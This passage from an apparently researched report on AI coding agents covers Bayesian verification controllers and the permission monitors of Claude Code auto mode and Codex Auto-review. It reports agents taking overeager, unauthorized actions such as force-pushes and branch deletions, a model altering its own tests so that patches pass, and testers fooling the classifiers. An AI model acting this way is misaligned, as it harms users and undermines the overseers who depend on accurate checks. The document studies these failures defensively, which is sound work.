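This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state is hidden, and each action either changes it or reveals something about it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The controller can therefore replace the history with the number of steps left, a list of the critics already used, and b.

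### Updating the belief

After a critic passes the program, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b₊ = P(pass | correct) × b / [P(pass | correct) × b + P(pass | wrong) × (1 − b)]

The critic's likelihoods are P(pass | correct), the share of correct programs it passes, and P(pass | wrong), the share of wrong programs it passes. After a fail, the same formula gives the new belief b₋ when we replace the two pass rates with the corresponding fail rates.

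Suppose b is 0.3 and the critic passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 such programs, 300 are correct, and 270 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 210 of those pass. A pass therefore raises the belief to 270/480 = 0.56, and a fail lowers it to 30/520 = 0.06.

Combining several critics is easier with odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. Each pass from a critic like this one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A second independent pass would raise the belief to 0.79, and a third to 0.92.

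Regenerating changes the program itself, so the belief changes differently:

b′ = b × (1 − break) + (1 − b) × fix

"Fix" is the probability that regenerating turns a wrong program into a correct one, and "break" is the probability of the reverse. If fix is 0.15 and break is 0.10, regenerating after the fail above raises the belief from 0.06 to 0.19. Like the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues studied, regenerating helps only if success is unlikely enough without it, which here means that b must be below fix/(fix + break), or 0.6. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured boundaries from 0.29 to 0.95 in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, so a belief of 0.5 would be a reason to revise in one setting and to stop in another.

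### What each action is worth

Let R be the reward for a correct program, and let V, K and G be the costs of the verifier, the critic and regenerating. W(b) is the expected value of acting as well as possible from belief b onward. The four actions are then worth:

- Verify: bR − V
- Consult a critic: P(pass) × W(b₊) + P(fail) × W(b₋) − K
- Regenerate: W(b′) − G
- Stop: 0

W(b) is the largest of these values. The controller can solve this seemingly circular definition by working backwards from the last step, when it can only verify or stop.

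In the example, suppose R is 100 and K is 2. If the verifier costs 50, verifying at once is worth 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20. If the controller consults the critic first, there is a 48% chance of a pass, after which verifying is worth 56.25 − 50 = 6.25. The controller stops after a fail, so the critic's answer is worth 0.48 × 6.25 = 3. Subtracting the critic's cost, K, leaves a gain of 1.

| Verifier cost | Verify at once | Consult the critic, verify after a pass | Stop | Best action |
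|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 22.6 | 0 | Verify |
| 50 | −20 | 1 | 0 | Consult |
| 90 | −60 | −18.2 | 0 | Stop |

With this one critic, consulting it is best when the verifier costs between about 10 and 52. Below that range, the critic saves too little to be worth consulting. Above it, running the verifier isn't worthwhile even after the critic gives a pass.

At a verifier cost of 50, adding a second, independent critic with the same error rates would raise the plan's value from 1 to 6. It wouldn't help at a cost of 90, where the belief has to exceed 0.9. Three passes in a row would raise the belief that high, but they happen only 24% of the time, so the expected gain is about 0.5 points, less than the 3.6 the critics would cost.

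Regenerating is also hard to justify here. Suppose the verifier costs 50, regenerating costs 10 and breaks 10% of correct programs, and the controller consults the critic once more after regenerating. Then regenerating after a fail is worthwhile only if it fixes at least 42% of wrong programs.

### Estimating the likelihoods

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues generated three programs for each task, then ran every critic and the verifier on all of them. They used three quarters of the tasks to estimate the probabilities and the rest to test the controller. The estimate of a critic's pass rate is

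(passes + 1) / (programs + 2)

They estimated each critic's pass rate separately for correct and wrong programs, adding one pass and one fail to the counts. A critic that passed all of 10 correct programs therefore gets an estimate of 11/12 instead of 1. Without this adjustment, a single fail from that critic would set the belief that a program is correct to zero, and no other critic could raise it. The fix and break probabilities come from a separate set of revised programs, with the same adjustment.

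A critic's usefulness depends on the gap between its pass rates for correct and wrong programs, which is 0.6 in the example. The public tests had gaps of 0.70 to 0.99 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems whose public tests resemble the hidden ones. On the short functions of MBPP+, the gap for GPT-5 mini's programs was only 0.07. The syntax check was nearly useless on most short functions, because models rarely write code that doesn't parse. Claude Haiku's reviews had gaps above 0.7 on a bug-fixing benchmark, but on some contest problems the gap was slightly negative, so it passed wrong programs more often than correct ones. A fixed rule that requires a pass from every critic would still rely on such a reviewer, whereas Bayes' rule gives its answers almost no weight.

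### Looking one step or three steps ahead

The researchers tested two planners. The greedy planner looks one step ahead. It treats a regenerated program as a first attempt, so it ignores the fix and break probabilities and can't plan a series of revisions. The three-step planner uses those probabilities to compute the best action for 51 values of b and up to three remaining steps. It stores the results in a table, so choosing an action during a run takes almost no time.

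The published formula for the greedy planner assumes that verification always follows the critic. A planner that applied this formula literally would never consult a critic, because the average belief after the critic's answer equals the belief before it (0.48 × 0.56 + 0.52 × 0.06 = 0.3). The three-step planner avoids this problem because it can stop after a fail from the critic.

Planning further ahead helps only when revisions succeed often enough. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues put the minimum probability that a revision fixes the code at about 0.15. They measured a probability of about 0.07 on the hardest contest problems, where the two planners behaved alike when verification was expensive.

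### Three cost regimes

The experiment covered six models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nine benchmarks of contest problems, short functions, bug fixes and patches for real projects. The researchers compared the planners with simpler policies, such as verifying every program or verifying only when one chosen critic passes the program (a gate). They varied the verifier's cost and the reward over 7,020 combinations and recorded which policy earned the most. The best policy depended mainly on the ratio of cost to reward.

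- **Below about 0.1**, verifying everything usually won, because a critic saves too little.
- **Between about 0.1 and 1**, a gate on the public tests often won if they were highly informative. One pass or fail then settles the decision, and the other critics rarely change it.
- **Above about 1**, the Bayesian planners won.

The worked example with a single critic has the same three zones, but we learn little about combining evidence from the last one. If the verifier's cost V is at least R, the value of a correct program, bR − V can't be positive, so stopping is always the right choice. The planners can stop without verifying anything, whereas the simpler policies keep running the verifier. The comparison didn't include a policy that always stops.

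The largest reported gains, on the real-project benchmarks SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, also appear to come from stopping. On these benchmarks, running the verifier subtracted 90 points and a passing solution earned 100. Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the planners beat verifying everything by an average of 63.7 points per task. An agent that stopped immediately would beat verifying everything by 90 minus 100 times the pass rate, or an average of 62.4 points at the measured pass rates. The two planners earned exactly the same score in all twelve cases.

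Each of the six gains on SWE-bench Lite also matches 90 − 100k/75, where k is a whole number of correct patches and 75 is the size of the test set. This formula includes no cost for a critic, so the planners probably stopped without consulting one. Even a perfect critic that cost nothing would have added only 10 points per correct patch, or about 2.8 per task. A team with such costs could sensibly conclude from this result that it should not use the agent.

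On the other seven benchmarks, with a verifier cost of only 5, the three-step planner ranged from about 5 points worse to 12 points better than verifying everything. The greedy planner lost more than 15 points in 12 of the 42 combinations. A gate was sometimes clearly better than both planners. On easy contest problems, gating GPT-5 mini's programs on the public tests gained 10.8 points, while the three-step planner gained less than 1 and the greedy planner lost 9.1.

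Simple rules would probably do even better with current agents. The programs in this experiment were single attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. In the work by Edwards and Schuster described earlier, the same model solved about 70% as an agent with tools. With a starting belief of 0.7, verifying immediately is worthwhile whenever the verifier costs less than 70% of the reward.

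### The belief as a confidence score

The belief can also serve as a confidence score when something else controls the agent. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b run an existing agent on contest problems, then calculated the belief, b, for the final program from the tool results.

They measured the score with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which *ReDAct* (2026) describes. To calculate it, the analyst discards the least certain programs one by one and records the share of correct programs among those that remain. The PRR is the area by which this curve exceeds the curve for random discarding, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking. A PRR of 0 means the score ranks programs no better than chance, and a PRR of 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The analyst usually stops after discarding half of the programs because rejecting more is rarely practical, as *Efficient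 Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) explains.

Suppose four of ten programs are wrong, and the five least certain, starting with the least certain, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong and right. Discarding these five raises the share of correct programs among those remaining from 60% to 80%. A perfect ranking would have reached 100% after four discards. The PRR is about 0.6.

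| Score | Medium problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian belief | 0.820 | 0.911 | 0.866 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Share of tool checks passed | 0.842 | 0.747 | 0.795 |
| Perplexity | 0.156 | 0.578 | 0.367 |

Perplexity is a version of the token score that corrects for length. The belief did best on average, but counting the passed checks did slightly better on the medium problems. The belief's advantage on the hard problems makes sense, because counting treats a passed syntax check and a passed test as equal evidence. The test sets were a quarter of the tasks, only about 52 medium and 26 hard problems, and the published table gives no margins of error. These figures are not comparable with the AUROCs in earlier sections, where random guessing scores 0.5.

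### When critics make the same mistakes

Multiplying the odds for each pass is valid only if the critics err independently. More precisely, once we know whether a program is correct, one critic's answer must not help predict another's. Two reviewers built on similar models will often misread a request in the same way, which breaks this condition.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine language models from seven families. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human annotators decided the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

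k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli didn't test code, and the coding controller's three critics are more varied than nine language models. But a public test and a reviewer can still miss the same unusual input.

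Suppose the second critic in the example is effectively a copy of the first. After two passes, the controller calculates a belief of 0.79 when the true probability is still 0.56. At a verifier cost of 70, it calculates an expected gain of 9 points from verifying, when the true expected result is a loss of 14.

*Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) suggests weakening each critic's evidence by raising its likelihoods to a power below 1. With a power of one half, two copies of a critic count as one. If Kohli's figure applied to nine critics like the one in the example, a power of 2.2/9 would be a reasonable first guess. Nine passes would then raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.82 instead of 0.9999. A team would still need to check the power against its own labelled cases.

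### When a revision changes what a pass means

The controller uses the same likelihoods for a first attempt and for a revised program, which is risky if the agent revised the program to satisfy the same critic that then judges it. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both patches and tests for 449 issues. Of the 229 patches that passed the model's own test at the first attempt, 21.8% failed the benchmark's checks. Another 22 passed the model's test only after a loop of revisions, in which the model mostly changed the patch and occasionally the test, and 63.6% of these failed the benchmark's checks.

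Part of the difference arises because issues that need revision are harder. But a controller that gave a pass after revision the same weight as a pass on the first attempt would be badly overconfident about the revised patches. A developer can estimate separate likelihoods for revised programs, or hide one critic's results from the model that writes the code. Ahmed and colleagues found that hiding the test's contents didn't solve the problem. When the model saw only limited feedback, 57% to 72% of the patches that passed after revision still failed the benchmark's checks.

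The Bayesian controller's experiment couldn't detect this problem because none of its programs were written in response to a critic's complaint. It replayed saved programs, and "regenerate" meant taking the next of three independent attempts. The three-step planner's fix and break probabilities came from real revisions, which may behave differently from fresh attempts.

Wu and colleagues tested a similar belief-based rule on actual revisions, mostly of answers to maths problems by small, older models. They used mismatched prompts to make revisions harmful. After five forced rounds of revision, the share of correct answers fell from 70% to 12%. The belief-based rule stopped early, leaving 72% of answers correct, which isn't significantly different from never revising.

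The rule failed when the gap between the verifier's two acceptance rates was only 0.03. The researchers had estimated those rates without labelled answers, and the estimate was far off. The rule kept revising, and the share of correct answers fell from 80% to 22%. A much simpler rule kept 79% correct. It replaced the current answer only if the new one received at least five more of the verifier's eight votes.

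### Costs and the reliability of the verifier

The planners also need cost estimates, and a single average can be misleading. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues set the verifier's cost on SWE-bench to 90. In their measurements, the tests for one project took around 670 seconds, while another group of runs failed in under a second. With a single cost for both groups, the controller will make poor decisions for at least one of them. On MBPP+, the full tests took 0.05 seconds and the language model's review took 1.24 seconds, so the critic, supposedly the lower-cost check, was about 25 times slower than the verifier.

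The researchers did not measure the reward but fixed it at 100 to set the scale, then repeated the calculation with other values. A team must decide for itself how many minutes of waiting a correct patch is worth.

The model also assumes that only a verified program earns anything, but real agents can hand over a patch without running the full tests. If a wrong patch loses L, handing it over unverified is worth bR − (1 − b)L. With b at 0.56 after a pass and L at 100, that is about 12 points, twice as much as verifying first when verification deducts 50 points. If the action could do irreversible harm, L would be much larger and the controller shouldn't skip the check.

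Finally, the verifier can be wrong. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback. In the example, if only half of the verified patches earn the reward, verifying after a pass is worth 28 − 50 = −22 instead of 6. Tests also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the audited problems, which were ones that models often failed. These errors also affect the likelihoods, because the controller learns the likelihoods from programs that the verifier has labelled.

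### Should the controller be Bayesian?

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argue that an agent's controller should be Bayesian, although the language models inside the agent needn't be. As described earlier, a model's token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a task will succeed, and making the model itself update its beliefs by Bayes' rule takes a lot of computation and has had little success. A controller only has to track a few facts that matter to the decision, such as whether the code will pass its tests. It can estimate each tool's reliability from past outcomes, and it treats a model's stated confidence as one more noisy signal.

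*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) provides the best support for keeping the decision outside the model. In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, a language model estimated the probabilities and a standard planning algorithm used the estimates to make a plan. The plan took 29.9 minutes of work per task, the same as a plan based on the true probabilities. When the language model chose each action itself, the task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The estimates were good enough for planning, so the extra time came from how the model used them.

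Rough estimates are often enough because an error matters only if it crosses a decision threshold. In Vatsa and Eiers's example, a failed test job may be a real bug or a random failure. With their costs, asking a person is best when the probability of a real bug is between 0.125 and 0.75, so an estimate of 0.3 leads to the same choice as the true value of 0.5.

However, on real software work, a computed policy hasn't clearly beaten the simple rule a team would otherwise use. On failed test jobs at Mozilla, Vatsa and Eiers's controller cost $14.16 per failure, compared with $13.23 for rerunning the test once and then asking a person, though the difference wasn't significant. On bug reports for the Python library SymPy, their controller solved 19 of 63 runs, the same as a rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test. The controller could decide only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns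 in advance, because most of the work was writing code. When it merely suggested stopping, the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that prompts and fixed workflows perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities. They expect Bayesian control to matter more as tasks get longer, mistakes become more serious and agents use more tools. That is plausible, but under those conditions reviewers are also most likely to make the same errors, and past data are least likely to match the new task.

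For now, the calculation seems most useful for choosing a simple rule in advance. A team that knows its agent's usual success rate, its public tests' two pass rates and the costs can fill in the table from the worked example. If one rule is best across the plausible range of costs, the agent can follow it without tracking a belief. Tracking a belief is worth the effort when the best action changes from task to task and several different critics each provide part of the evidence.

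## Judging the risk of an action: Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review

A command can run correctly and still do harm, for example by deleting a colleague's branch from a shared server. Before running such a command, the agent has to judge how much harm it could do and whether the user authorized it.

Coding agents used to leave both judgements to the user by asking for permission at each risky step. In March 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code called auto mode, in which a second model decides instead. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April.

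### How auto mode decides

At launch, Anthropic described three tiers of actions.

1. Reading and searching files runs at once, and so does anything that matches a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that always allows the code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

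Claude Code sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier first reads the session and outputs a single token, yes to block the action or no to allow it. It is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first filter, so the slower step seldom runs.

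The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It removes the output because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4512, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that number from a list of the user's jobs or guessed it.

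After a block, the agent must look for a safer way to continue and must not try to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has since changed several of these details. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview for one subscription plan, but according to its *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. It also reads the project's file of standing instructions. When a command would discard unsaved work, Anthropic's software first checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. A run with no user present used to end after too many blocked actions, but now it skips the blocked action and continues.

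At launch, the agent received the classifier's reason for a block. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores the action on an internal severity scale and writes no explanation. This may make it harder for the agent to recover, since it has to guess which alternative would pass.

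### Auto-review and the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer enforces whatever the model decides. In the default setup, the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands, but it has no network access. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

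The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its input includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the output of tools. It can also run read-only checks. It could therefore find out where job 4512 came from, but it also reads text that Anthropic withholds from its classifier because the text may be hostile. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them.

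After a denial, Codex gives the agent a reason. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then allow one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks the retry. Auto-review is optional, and the user is the reviewer by default.

Both designs leave some risks unchecked. Auto-review does not evaluate damage an agent does inside the sandbox, and auto mode's classifier does not evaluate edits to the project's own files.

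### Two sets of error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour (where the agent went beyond what the user had authorized), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Synthetic leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

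The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it allows some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so a better estimate of harm would not have prevented them. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server.

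Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. Its miss rate of about 10% can't be compared directly with the 17% for Anthropic's classifier, because the tests are too different. OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic, which may have made them easier to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed three times as many real overeager actions as synthetic leaks, though these are also different kinds of harm.

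The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI's 99.1% covers only requests to leave the sandbox. It measures agreement with users who had approved those requests, and their approval doesn't prove that the requests were harmless. In the snapshot, the seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a third system, also called Auto-review, in the code editor Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, a figure that also depends on which actions reach the classifier.

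Even within one product, whether an alarm is false depends on what the operator permits. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) scored the same 170 decisions against three operators' policies and concluded that a gate has no single false-positive rate.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI report that testers have misled their classifiers into approving actions that should have been blocked, and neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee.

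### What a block means when danger is rare

To interpret a particular block, a user also needs to know how common dangerous actions are. Suppose it is one in 1,000. With Anthropic's launch figures, a million actions would divide like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 830 | 3,996 | 4,826 |
| Allowed | 170 | 995,004 | 995,174 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

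About 17% of the blocked actions and about 1 in 5,900 of the allowed ones are dangerous. (The miss rate is also 17%, but this is a coincidence.) If one action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the blocked actions and 1 in 580 of the allowed ones would be dangerous. If one in 10,000 were, the figures would be 2% and 1 in 59,000.

The small test set makes the estimate for allowed actions much more uncertain than the estimate for blocked ones. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, a true miss rate of 9% would mean that 1 in 11,000 allowed actions is dangerous, and a miss rate of 30% would mean 1 in 3,300. The dangerous share of blocked actions would only fall from 19% to 15%.

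After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once. If a retry takes a minute, even five wrong blocks for every right one are worthwhile as long as the average dangerous action would lose more than about five minutes.

The reasoning step is harder to justify when the potential harm is serious. In the same million actions, it allows 80,919 harmless actions that the quick filter would have blocked, and 104 dangerous ones. This saves about 780 minutes of retries for each extra dangerous action. The reasoning step is therefore worthwhile if the average dangerous action loses less than 13 hours, which is likely for a local file and unlikely for a production database. It would make sense to use the reasoning step for local files but keep the filter's stricter decisions for production databases.

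### Combining harm with authorization

A yes-or-no verdict can't convey that distinction because it omits both the probability of harm and its size. As the first section showed, a tiny chance of a disaster can be worse than a much larger chance of a minor loss. A classifier could allow both kinds of action without telling the user which was riskier.

Anthropic's two 0-to-10 scales, described earlier, for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked, suggest a better rule. A developer could convert each harm score into a loss L, in minutes, and use labelled past cases to convert each explicitness score into u, the chance that the user did not want the action. If h is the chance that the harm occurs when the action runs, the agent should go ahead without asking when

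h × u × L < c

where c is the cost of a question. This is the earlier threshold for asking, applied to authorization. In the invented examples below, h is 1 and c is 5 minutes.

| Request | Action | Harm score | L | u | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up after the tests" | Overwrite a scratch file | 0 | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | Run |
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete a merged local branch | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 | Run |
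| "Clean up old branches" | Delete unmerged remote branches | 7 | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | Ask |
| "Delete `fix-login` from the server" | Delete that remote branch | 7 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | Run |

A limit on harm alone would block both remote deletions, including the one the user explicitly asked for, while a limit on explicitness alone would make the agent ask about the scratch file.

The 0.03% is the weak point because, by the 3/n bound from the first section, a team would need about 10,000 cases without an error to support it. A fixed prohibition is therefore safer than an estimate for the worst harms. Anthropic's current rules include such prohibitions. A "hard deny" rule, such as the built-in one against leaking data, blocks an action whatever the user has asked for. A user can override a "soft deny" rule, such as the one against force-pushing, with an explicit request. "Force-push this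 branch" is explicit enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

Estimating L requires knowing more than the type of command. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether the system offers a way to undo it, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone lasting access. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also considers how many other systems or people depend on what the action affects, and it distinguishes technical from practical reversibility. For example, an agent can take down a file it published by mistake, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

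A team can weight a classifier's errors in the same way. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gave triple weight to unneeded permissions in its most sensitive group. With that weighting, the permission to read databases alone accounted for 34% of one classifier's remaining risk. An unweighted error rate would have made that problem look smaller.

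### AmPermBench: limits that nobody stated

The rule also depends on u, and users often don't state their limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to an agent, such as to clean up stored files. Each request has a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. In this first independent test of auto mode, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something.

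Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. On the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the requests for their ambiguity.

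In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They then added one sentence to each request to state its limits (for example, that the agent may delete only files the user owns in the development environment) and had each product judge the same recorded actions again. The AUROC columns are calculated from the other figures, as they were for accept-or-reject verdicts on patches.

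| | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked | AUROC | Allowed, limits stated | Blocked, limits stated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 0.55 | 8% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 0.48 | 20–26% | 3% | about 0.87 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 0.45 | 20% | 2% | 0.89 |

With the original requests, all three products performed close to chance. The table isn't a fair ranking of them, because each judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 forbidden actions while Codex's proposed 84. Claude Code's classifier was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes. Gomes and McPeak look for this instability when they test Cursor's classifier, because it usually means the instructions are too vague to settle the case.

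Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that the user hadn't included in the request and that didn't appear in any tool's output. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, a reviewer can't know that a colleague's files are off limits. Most of the errors therefore came from missing information, though a cautious reviewer could have blocked the action and had the agent ask the user. Codex missed 77 of its 84 forbidden actions with GPT-5.6 Luna and 82 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

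Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Real users won't do as well, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were always complete and correct. Claude Code's classifier applies limits that the user states in conversation, but these can be lost when the software shortens a long session, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

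Codex's reviewer rates harm and authorization separately, and the November test also shows how it combines them. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the effect was small or reversible.

The rule h × u × L < c also allows an unwanted action if the loss is small enough. That is reasonable when the user has said nothing about the action. But once the user has ruled it out, the agent has no good reason to weigh the prohibition against convenience, and the reviewer should enforce it.

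### Running the command before judging it

Sometimes a reviewer can't estimate the harm of a command from its text. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile lists under `clean`. In most projects it deletes files that the next build will recreate, but a faulty Makefile could also delete source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Caper. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment), runs the command in the container with the network switched off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to reach. A reviewing model compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

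Caper was tested on 102 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, a project's own tool destroys a file the user needs. The other task has the same request and command, but its tool is harmless.

| What the reviewer receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The session only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The session and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
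| The session and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the reviewer's estimates stayed so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless counterparts of the dangerous tasks. Half a second in a sandbox replaces a doubtful estimate of harm with a nearly certain one, which illustrates the value of information. Claude Code's auto mode let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, but Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so this figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own classifier works.

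Caper can't undo effects outside the container. An agent can use it to try a local deletion, but not to try deleting branches from a shared server.

### How much people catch

Asking for permission is only useful if the user pays attention. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one action in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to read plans more critically than permission prompts.

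In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test comparing how often auto mode and human testers stopped dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed 6 that the testers had stopped.

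The testers also became less careful, an effect known as approval fatigue. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about, so developers guarding their own production server would probably catch more. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's misses in real use mostly involved cases where it was unclear whether the user had consented. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study and published the results. The gap is so wide that a large advantage for the classifier on obvious dangers is still believable, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well an attentive developer would do.

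Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The earlier calculation assumed that a user who is asked will always catch a dangerous action, but a prompt that stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions removes only 13.6% of the expected loss. If that loss is 20 minutes, the prompt saves 2.7 minutes on average and takes 5. After 50 prompts, when the detection rate is 5%, it saves only 1 minute. An agent that asks about every command therefore wastes the user's time and makes the user less likely to notice a dangerous one. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes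 changes to production systems themselves, and they will do that better if the agent hasn't already asked them about 50 harmless actions.

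## From single steps to long runs: why step confidence does not add up

A coding task can take 50 steps or more, but most of the estimates so far concern a single action or a finished patch. A naive estimate of a whole run's chance of success multiplies the chances that each step is right. For 50 steps at 99% each, this gives 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning an error at step 3 doesn't make an error at step 4 more likely. It also assumes that the agent can't recover from an error, so one wrong step ruins the run. Neither assumption holds for coding agents. An agent that misreads a settings file will probably make a wrong edit next, and an agent that mistypes a command usually sees the error message and tries again.

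If the steps aren't independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 50%, if each step fails in a different 1% of runs, to 99%, if all the steps fail in the same 1%. If the steps are independent but the agent repairs 60% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps do lasting damage, and the figure rises to 82%.

### Two steps and one coin

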